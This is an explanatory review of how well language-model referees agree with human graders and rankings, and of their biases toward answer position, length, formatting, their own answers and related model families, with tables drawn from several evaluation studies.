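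That example is unusually favourable. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.36 for the first draft and 0.43 for the final version. A model that ranks first on a generated rubric may therefore rank much lower on an expert's. Adding criteria is not enough to fix this. Combining five drafts into one rubric, with 103 criteria on average, gave a correlation of 0.40, slightly lower than Rubricon achieved with 32.

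Expert rubrics also have flaws. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because some of the criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the reference answers people wrote for HealthBench did not score highly on its own rubrics. Either those answers omit things that matter, or the rubrics include criteria that a good answer need not meet.

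Graders can also work without a fixed list of criteria. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole, so they can object to faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. OpenAI calls this "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

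## How far do referee models agree with people?

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers usually test a referee by comparing its verdicts with people's preferences. In the best-known result, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time when ties were left out, about as often as people agreed with each other. Newer referees do little better on the same test, and one likely reason is that people often disagree about which answers are better.

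### GPT-4 and people in 2023

Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers by six models to the MT-Bench questions. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first turn:

| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
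| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. In the right-hand column, GPT-4's verdict also counts as a tie if it changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

A referee model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other by choosing the answer most people prefer. Suppose each question has two answers, and 80 per cent of people prefer the first. A referee that always chooses the first answer agrees with a random person 80 per cent of the time, but two random people agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

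When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. Many of these disagreements were probably over answers of similar quality, although a confident explanation may also have swayed some people.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders who choose at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

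kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' shares for each label, summed over all labels. If both graders choose A half the time and B half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An observed agreement of 85 per cent then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70.

Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, had two referee models mark the same 9,874 checklist items:

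| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

DeepSeek and Qwen agreed on 92.8 per cent of the items. But DeepSeek passed 82.1 per cent of them and Qwen passed 88.0 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.821 × 0.880 + 0.179 × 0.120, or about 0.744. Kappa is 0.717, hardly more than in the example with 85 per cent agreement.

### Twenty-one referees on three benchmarks

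Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 referees from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. Each benchmark consists of pairs of answers:

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer a person preferred, or a tie | 78.8–85.1 | 0.38–0.51 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer is the "chosen" one | 82.9–95.6 | 0.62–0.90 |
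| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is correct | 64.5–96.4 | 0.27–0.88 |

The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. A referee that is right 95 per cent of the time then picks A 95 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is also 0.95 and kappa is 0. To avoid this, Norman and colleagues put the answers in random order before measuring agreement.

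They conclude that raw agreement on MT-Bench overstates the referees' ability by 34 to 41 points because it doesn't correct for chance. In their example, a referee with 85 per cent agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. But chance cannot explain a gap that large. They put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.78. Even if it were one half, kappa would be 0.70.

Ties explain much of the remaining difference between raw agreement and kappa. The raw figure of 85 per cent excludes every comparison that people called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an observed agreement of 65 per cent, close to the 66 per cent that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. On this estimate, counting ties lowers agreement from 85 to 65 per cent, and correcting for chance then gives the kappa of 0.48.

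RewardBench offers a check because its labels include no ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 93.7 per cent of them. Applied to that figure, the formula for two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.874, close to the published 0.873. On MT-Bench, the same formula would convert the model's 83.2 per cent agreement to a kappa of 0.66, but the published value is 0.435.

Norman and colleagues also attribute the smaller gap between raw agreement and kappa on RewardBench to its mix of labels. A simpler explanation is that referees make fewer errors there. When two labels are equally common, the gap equals the share of wrong verdicts. The referees were wrong on about 9 per cent of the pairs on average, and the average gap was about 10 points.

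The study still shows that "85 per cent agreement" is a poor description of how a referee does on all of MT-Bench, because that figure covers only the comparisons in which people had a clear preference. Comparisons between similar models produce many near-ties, and referees and people often disagree about whether those have a winner. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in models' answers, found that eight referees also differed widely in how often they declared ties, which affected both their raw agreement and their kappas.

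### Agreeing with people who disagree

A kappa of 0.38 to 0.51 is about the level people reach with each other on MT-Bench. The 63 per cent agreement between two people, with ties counted, corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works for more than two graders, and found 0.478 between people. The 21 referees' alphas with the human labels range from 0.36 to 0.51. Only the top two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are above 0.478.

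The people who labelled MT-Bench contradicted each other, so no referee can agree with all their labels, and the benchmark does little to distinguish better referees from worse ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were released over almost two years, but their kappas on MT-Bench are 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, their kappas are 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

The same kappa can therefore be good on one task and poor on another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 referees with people whose average kappa with each other was 0.801. It classed 27 of the referees as performing at human level, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had a kappa of 0.768. A referee with a kappa of 0.51 would be far below human level on that task.

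Agreement between referees and people is harder to interpret when each comparison has only one human vote. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes in which twelve referees judged the same pairs of answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter had chosen it only 60.6 per cent of the time. The referees may share a preference that voters lack, or the voters may have made many hasty or unusual choices, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

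### Why a referee's rank depends on the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. The rankings differ partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together. By a rough calculation, each has a sampling margin of error of about ±0.03. Fifth and seventeenth place are only 0.035 apart, so another set of questions could easily reorder the referees between them.

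The two benchmarks also test different abilities. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the same model wrote both, their style is similar, so a referee usually has to find the mistake.

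Picking the correct answer from a JudgeBench pair is about as hard as solving the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6 per cent of the questions itself and picked the correct answer in 56.6 per cent of the pairs. The corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 64.6 and 64.3 per cent. The two scores differ more within subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75 per cent against 59) but worse in coding (60 per cent against 74). A model can be good at predicting which chat answer people will like and still fail on JudgeBench because it can't solve the problems.

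The choice of GPT-4o to write the answers also affects how well each referee scores. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a referee fell from 64.3 to 44.8 per cent, and GPT-4o came first with 53.9 per cent. GPT-4o may therefore rank eighteenth on JudgeBench in the newer study partly because the benchmark uses its own answers.

More reasoning helps on such pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9 per cent at its highest. To treat the referees alike, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited reasoning where they could, so several of the models might do better on JudgeBench in normal use.

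Repeating the test does not reveal which referees are good. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally consistent across repeated runs, with alphas of 0.979 and 0.974. Yet their kappas with the correct labels were 0.29 and 0.88. A referee that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be right only half the time if the correct answers were evenly split between the two positions. (Qwen 3 8B in fact had the strongest position bias of the 21.)

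### Agreement on answers and agreement on rankings

Most people use referees to find out which model is better, and for that purpose, which model the errors favour can matter more than how many there are. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 70 of 100 questions. One referee gives the wrong verdict on 30 per cent of the questions, whichever model should have won. It gives A 49 of its 70 wins and 9 of B's 30, so A still wins, 58 to 42. Another referee makes only 25 errors, but all of them favour B, so B wins, 55 to 45.

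| | People | Referee with even errors | Referee with one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for A | 70 | 58 | 45 |
| Agreement with people | – | 70% | 75% |
| Kappa | – | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Better model | A | A | B |

The referee with the higher kappa gets the ranking wrong. The other referee's even errors only shrink A's lead. On average, they turn a true win rate of w into 0.3 + 0.4w, which is above one half whenever w is.

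However, *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that when a referee treats all models alike, their true ranking is guaranteed to be recoverable if there are two possible marks, but not if there are three or more. For example, suppose a referee gives a 1 to every answer that deserves a 2, and marks all other answers correctly. Model X deserves a 2 on every question. Model Y deserves a 1 on 60 per cent of questions and a 3 on the rest, an average of 1.8. The referee gives X an average of 1.0 and Y an average of 1.8, so it ranks the weaker model higher.

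Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well referees rank real models. They had 48 referees, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, score 63 models' answers to 500 instructions, and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The best referee reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so this referee ordered about 91 per cent of the pairs as people did.

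Referees often overrated or underrated particular models. Many put Athene-70B first, well above its place in the human ranking. They also tended to underrate an older version of GPT-4, which people ranked 27th and referees gave a median rank of 38th. Referees whose favouritism varied more from model to model generally produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). The referees that did best on a separate test of single verdicts were not always the best at ranking models.

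Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same data, 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models:

| Referee | Kappa on single comparisons | Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The kappas are low partly because the researchers removed human ties but let the referees declare them. Ties made up between 12 and 22 per cent of each referee's verdicts, and every one counts as a disagreement. Even so, the top two referees ranked the models almost exactly as people did, and they needed fewer comparisons than people. For 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts were enough to identify the preferred model reliably, while eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes.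 Luna failed to identify the preferred model reliably for 16 of the 23 pairs, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance.

Han and Kim predicted that rankings would hold up well even with low kappas, but their results did not support this for the group as a whole. A good ranking is possible with a low kappa, but not guaranteed. The two small models' preferences were closer than Claude Opus 5.5's to those of Arena's voters, but this doesn't show that the small models are better judges of quality.

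Both kinds of agreement depend on how different the models are. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for the most unequal ones. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) found the same pattern with scores out of 10. When the referee's scores for two systems differed by less than 2 points, it agreed with the human choice in 11 of 22 cases, no better than chance. When they differed by 4 points or more, it agreed in all 29. A list that mixes strong and weak models will therefore produce a high rank correlation more easily than a list of closely matched ones.

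Training on human votes can make a grader sensitive to much smaller differences. In July 2026 Arena, formerly LMArena, introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's rating before enough people have voted. It uses a reward model trained on millions of votes, and its rankings of new models correlated with the later human results at above 0.98. When two models' ratings differed by over 10 points, it picked the better one more than 90 per cent of the time. On the Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning only about 51 per cent of comparisons. When the ratings differed by less than 5 points, the human votes could not separate the models either.

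## Which biases do referee models have?

A referee's errors can change a ranking if they favour particular models. Researchers therefore look for features that influence a verdict but have nothing to do with quality, such as where an answer appears in the prompt, how long it is, or whether the referee wrote it.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers usually test for a bias by having a referee compare two answers, then changing one irrelevant feature and repeating the comparison. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this method in a test called CALM, which covers 12 biases. In one example, both answers correctly work out that the dot product of two vectors is 11. A language model then adds a reference to an invented textbook to the weaker answer. The mathematics has not changed, so an unbiased referee should still prefer the other answer.

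The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after such a change. Referees also change some verdicts when they receive exactly the same prompt twice, so Ye and colleagues measured that as well. These are some of their results for pairs of answers to open-ended questions:

| Change | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 90.6% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
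| Swap the order of the answers | 56.6% | 77.6% | 83.2% |
| Add a fake citation | 66.2% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Say that most people prefer one answer | 68.8% | 79.1% | 61.0% |

The top row is the baseline for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 13.5 per cent of its verdicts after the fake citation and 8.5 per cent when nothing was different, so the citation itself probably explains only about 5 percentage points.

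Most effects were smaller on factual questions, where one answer was clearly better. Emotional language was an exception. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful or fearful tone, for example, still changed 20 to 35 per cent of the verdicts on these questions.

These referees date from 2024. A robustness rate also counts changes in both directions, so it can't show which answers a referee favours.

### Position

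Two numbers describe position bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the referee changes its preferred answer when the evaluator swaps the order. The average lean is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first is from one half.

Suppose a referee judges 100 pairs in both orders and flips on 20 of them. If it always chooses the answer shown first on those 20 pairs, 120 of its 200 verdicts go to the first answer, so its lean is 0.10. If it always chooses the first answer on ten of those pairs and the second on the other ten, the flip rate is still 20 per cent, but the lean is 0.

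Norman and colleagues found leans on MT-Bench from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same family can differ greatly: Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lean of 0.125. Here are some of the referees for which they measured both numbers:

| Referee | Lean, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
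| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flip about equally often on MT-Bench, but Qwen's flips mostly go in one direction. The leans and flip rates come from separate runs, and ties may affect them differently. (Without ties, a lean could never be more than half the flip rate, as some of these are.)

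Uncertainty seems to be part of the cause. The flip rate of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7 per cent on MT-Bench to 25.3 per cent on the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate referees on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models from 2024 and found that they flipped on 55.4 per cent of pairs. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8 per cent. A referee that tossed a coin for every verdict would flip on only half of the pairs, so uncertainty alone can't explain these rates, and the order itself must be influencing the verdict.

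The direction of the lean also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order changed its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of these pairs and the first both times on only one. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies with automated comparisons, one model had similar flip rates in two studies (8.8 and 8.5 per cent), but it leaned slightly towards the second statement in one and hardly at all in the other. An evaluator therefore can't measure a referee's lean on one task and subtract the same amount on every other task.

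*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias, but it used a much easier test. Five referees compared pairs of identical answers and could declare a tie. None favored one position over the other by more than 4 percentage points, even though one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had one of the largest position biases in Norman and colleagues' study. Referees can easily see that identical answers deserve a tie, so the result is weak evidence of how order affects close comparisons between different answers.

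MT-Bench counts a flip as a tie, which removes the referee's lean toward one position but doesn't show which answer is better. When a verdict flips, the referee has picked a different answer in each order, so if one answer is better, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. A flip therefore doesn't show that swapping the order made the referee less accurate, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. Awuni and colleagues add that counting flips as ties discards any weak but real preference the referee had on those pairs.

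The remedy that takes less computation is to put the answers in random order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this with referees that ranked five answers at a time. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent depending on its position, compared with 20 per cent if position had no effect.

### Length and formatting

Referees often prefer longer answers. According to Norman and colleagues, studies from 2023 attributed 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in verdicts to such effects. In 2024 AlpacaEval introduced a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

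Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become much smaller. For each of their 21 referees, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The largest correlation was 0.0103, and 17 of the 21 were below 0.005.

These correlations are surprisingly low. Better answers are often longer because they contain more, so even an unbiased referee's preferences should correlate somewhat with length. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction.

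The way the researchers combined the two orders could explain this. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than Y and wins in both orders. If the calculation always subtracts Y's length from X's but records only whether the first or second answer won, the longer answer seems to win when X comes first and lose when X comes second. The two results cancel, so the correlation is close to zero however much the referee favors long answers. Recording both length difference and winner by answer, or both by position, would prevent this. Until someone checks how the results were recorded, the figures are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

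Tests that control the content give a different picture. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing of value, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Three of the five referees preferred padding:

| Referee | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation in Norman and colleagues' study |
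|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is roughly ±0.25, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be chance, but the preferences of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance. All five referees also favoured longer answers when the length was useful, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it 88 to 100 per cent of the time.

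Studies of ordinary answers can't easily separate padding from useful detail, so the two results below don't show how often the longer answer was better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. They found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, even after allowing for which model wrote it. In *Democratic Preference Alignment*, the longer answer won only 53.7 per cent of about 149,000 comparisons.

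Length bias can be measured more cleanly if the correct verdicts are known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it as a referee's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. A referee that is correct 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 70 per cent in the second has a bias of 20 points. How often the longer answer is right doesn't affect the result, because the two accuracies are calculated separately.

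Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. He presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, a simple format for headings, bullet points and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown with a score of +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 with +0.68, and GPT-4o with only +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every referee except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

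An evaluator can remove differences in formatting by converting all answers to plain text, provided that formatting isn't part of the task. None of the nine strategies Soumik compared does this. The most successful one runs the same prompt with the answers in both orders, asking for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria before the verdict. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, to 69.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0 per cent. Some of this gain may come from ties, because the strategy records a tie whenever the two verdicts differ, and people also called many of these pairs ties. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the referees became less sensitive to length or formatting.

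### Self-preference

A referee model that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased. If its answers are better than a rival's on 80 of 100 questions, a perfect referee would also choose them 80 times. Self-preference is harmful only when the model chooses its own answer even though the other is better.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) separated the two cases with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Five models answered the questions and explained their choices, then compared their own answers with the other models'. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73 per cent, but its true rate was 66 per cent. The two smallest models underrated themselves.

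To find out why referees favour their own answers, Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the referee's own answer with synonyms. The referees became worse at recognising their own answers and chose their own wrong answers less often. The same changes had much less effect when a referee judged answers from two other models, so the lower quality of the edited answers can't be the main explanation.

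When they had the referee paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both were in its own style, self-preference increased, although they had expected it to fall further. With no difference in style, the referee chose the answer whose content it agreed with, usually its own. A model that has misunderstood a text will make the same mistake when it answers a question and when it grades the answers, and hiding the author can't correct that mistake.

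A referee may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the referee's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the referee is just as likely to choose that one, it has shown poor judgement but no special preference for itself. These are some of their results, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

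| Referee and task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions about long texts | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, questions about long texts | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On average, this control removed 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, but the results differed widely between models. On MMLU, strong self-preference remained in several of the larger models. The top two rows repeat Mahbub and Feng's setup and are consistent with their finding that harmful self-preference appeared only in the three larger models they tested. Asking the referee to reason before its verdict did not reliably help.

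Ansari and colleagues found much more self-preference in newer models. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither hiding who wrote each answer nor removing the grading criteria reduced the models' bias towards their own answers. On a sample of 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and slightly lower, at 1.15, with names shown. Without the grading criteria, it was 1.26 on 100 questions. Models evidently don't need a name to favour their own work, and the bias doesn't come from criteria that happen to suit their style.

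Other ways of measuring the same verdicts give quite different impressions:

| Referee | Places gained from its own verdict | Extra points on a 0–5 scale | Comparisons it awarded to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than the other referees did, probably because it gives everyone low marks, but it still ranked them above 94 per cent of the competition. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely chose its own answers because they were among the weakest, but it still placed them higher than the other referees did. Claude Opus 5 could hardly have ranked its own answers more than one place higher than the other referees did, because they already ranked them about second on average.

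The choice of measure also helps explain why Ansari and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Roytburg and colleagues'. Ansari and colleagues count every gap between a model's verdict on its own answer and the other models' verdicts. This includes gaps that arise because a model that rates a particular drug as the best treatment will both recommend it and reward answers that do. They had no completed physician review to show when such a rating was right. Roytburg and colleagues look only at the referee's worse answers and subtract the effect of general confusion. Their models are also mostly older, so part of the difference in results may be real.

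Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that some models are biased against their own answers. They used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, and counted how often a referee chose its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they counted how often the referee chose a preselected answer in both orders when both answers came from other models. Subtracting the baseline rate from the first rate gave +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat and −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others.

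This baseline does not show how other referees score the same answers. Most referees may score the style of LongCat's answers higher than that of Claude's. LongCat would then seem to favour itself and Claude to disfavour itself, even if neither judged its own answers by a different standard. Ansari and colleagues' comparison with other referees avoids this problem. The equal scores are also only approximate, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average.

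Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference with a prompt that has the referee choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on most of these criteria is chosen. Across four models with a strong bias, self-preference fell by 31.5 per cent on average, but more than half of the total improvement came from one model, LongCat. Not letting a model grade its own answers is a more dependable remedy.

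### Preference for related models

Choosing a different model as referee may not be enough to avoid bias if it belongs to the same family as the model being judged. Ansari and colleagues found that referees ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than referees from other families did. But that average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show how a model ranks answers from other models in its family.

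Awuni and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models without letting any referee judge its own output. Answers received 55.1 per cent support from referees of their own family and 48.3 per cent from other referees, a difference of 6.7 points before rounding. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for human judgements of quality.

Their study also compared how different referees treated the same answers, and found that Qwen and Yi each had a 7.6-point advantage with referees from their own family. Comparing a referee's support for its own family with its support for other families was misleading. Qwen seemed to favour itself by 16 points and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

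Familiarity may explain much of this. The referees gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers. Controlling for this difference weakened the link between family and verdict by 61 per cent. The result fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that changing two words can reduce the preference, but it doesn't prove that predictable text causes the preference.

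Newer referees show a similar tendency to favor their own model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as referees. After controlling for how strict each referee was and how good each model's responses were, it found that referees were somewhat less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports the same pattern among models that judge image descriptions, with a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of related Qwen-based models.

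The simplest precaution is to choose a referee from a family that isn't in the test. Training data can still link the referee to a tested model, though less visibly. If a developer trains a model on answers written by GPT-4, and GPT-4 then serves as referee, the model may score higher because its answers resemble GPT-4's. Researchers call this preference leakage. To avoid it, evaluators need to know which models helped produce the training data, and developers often don't disclose this.

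### Prompt wording and fake authority

The order of the grading instructions can affect a referee model's judgements, as can the order of the answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares rankings from a single fixed rubric order with rankings that balance several orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased referee in the study, the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38 per cent of cases. The study recommends shuffling the rubric order when the aim is only to improve the average correlation with human marks.

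A referee model's prompt should not include any statements about what other people think. In CALM, telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that most people preferred one answer changed 39 per cent of its verdicts, and the size of the claimed majority made little difference.

Fake citations are harder to prevent because they are part of the answer. Invented books and quotations influenced referees more than invented web addresses did. Ye and colleagues found that referees sometimes gave the citation as a reason for their choice. They recommend warning the referee about such tricks in the prompt and running a separate check for biased content before grading. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for this bias, each identified it in 84 per cent of cases. A program that checks whether the cited source exists would address the problem more directly.

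### Which biases can reverse a ranking?

Position bias mostly adds noise if every model appears equally often in each position. In *JEV versus LLMs*, scores from one order correlated at 0.982 with scores from the reverse order. But position bias can decide the result if some models appear in one position more often than others. If an evaluator always put a new model in the position that Gemini 2.5 Flash favours, a lean of 0.125 would let the new model win 62.5 per cent of its comparisons with an equally good rival, a lead of 89 Elo points.

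Even balanced noise, such as the changes caused by rubric order, matters when choosing the best answer to one question, because there are no other questions to average over.

Biases about length, formatting and model family favour the same models on every question, so they don't average out. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the average ranks of the second- and sixth-placed models were 1.25 places apart, slightly less than the 1.31 places associated with doubling an answer's length. Some of that association must reflect useful detail, but even a fraction of it could reorder the models in between. Awuni and colleagues note that a family advantage of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten.

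Whether self-preference changes the ranking depends on where the model would rank without it. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth when all eight referees' rankings were averaged. It ranked itself about 1.7 on average, so it would come first or second if it were the only referee. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself first, but the other referees also ranked it first on average, so its bias did not change who won.

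## Can panels or statistics correct a referee's errors?

Evaluators can reduce some biases by changing the prompt or the order of the answers, but no referee is free of errors. They can limit the effect of the remaining errors by combining the verdicts of several referees, or by having people grade a sample of the answers and using those grades to correct the score.

### Why several referees might beat one

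The case for a panel comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and jurors make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. If each referee is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 90 per cent. But if all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

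Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, tested a panel of three small models from different companies against GPT-4, then the usual choice of referee. The referees decided whether answers to factual questions matched an answer key. These are their Cohen's kappas with human marks on three datasets:

| Referee | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
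| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. It also put 89 per cent of pairs of chat models in the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-4.

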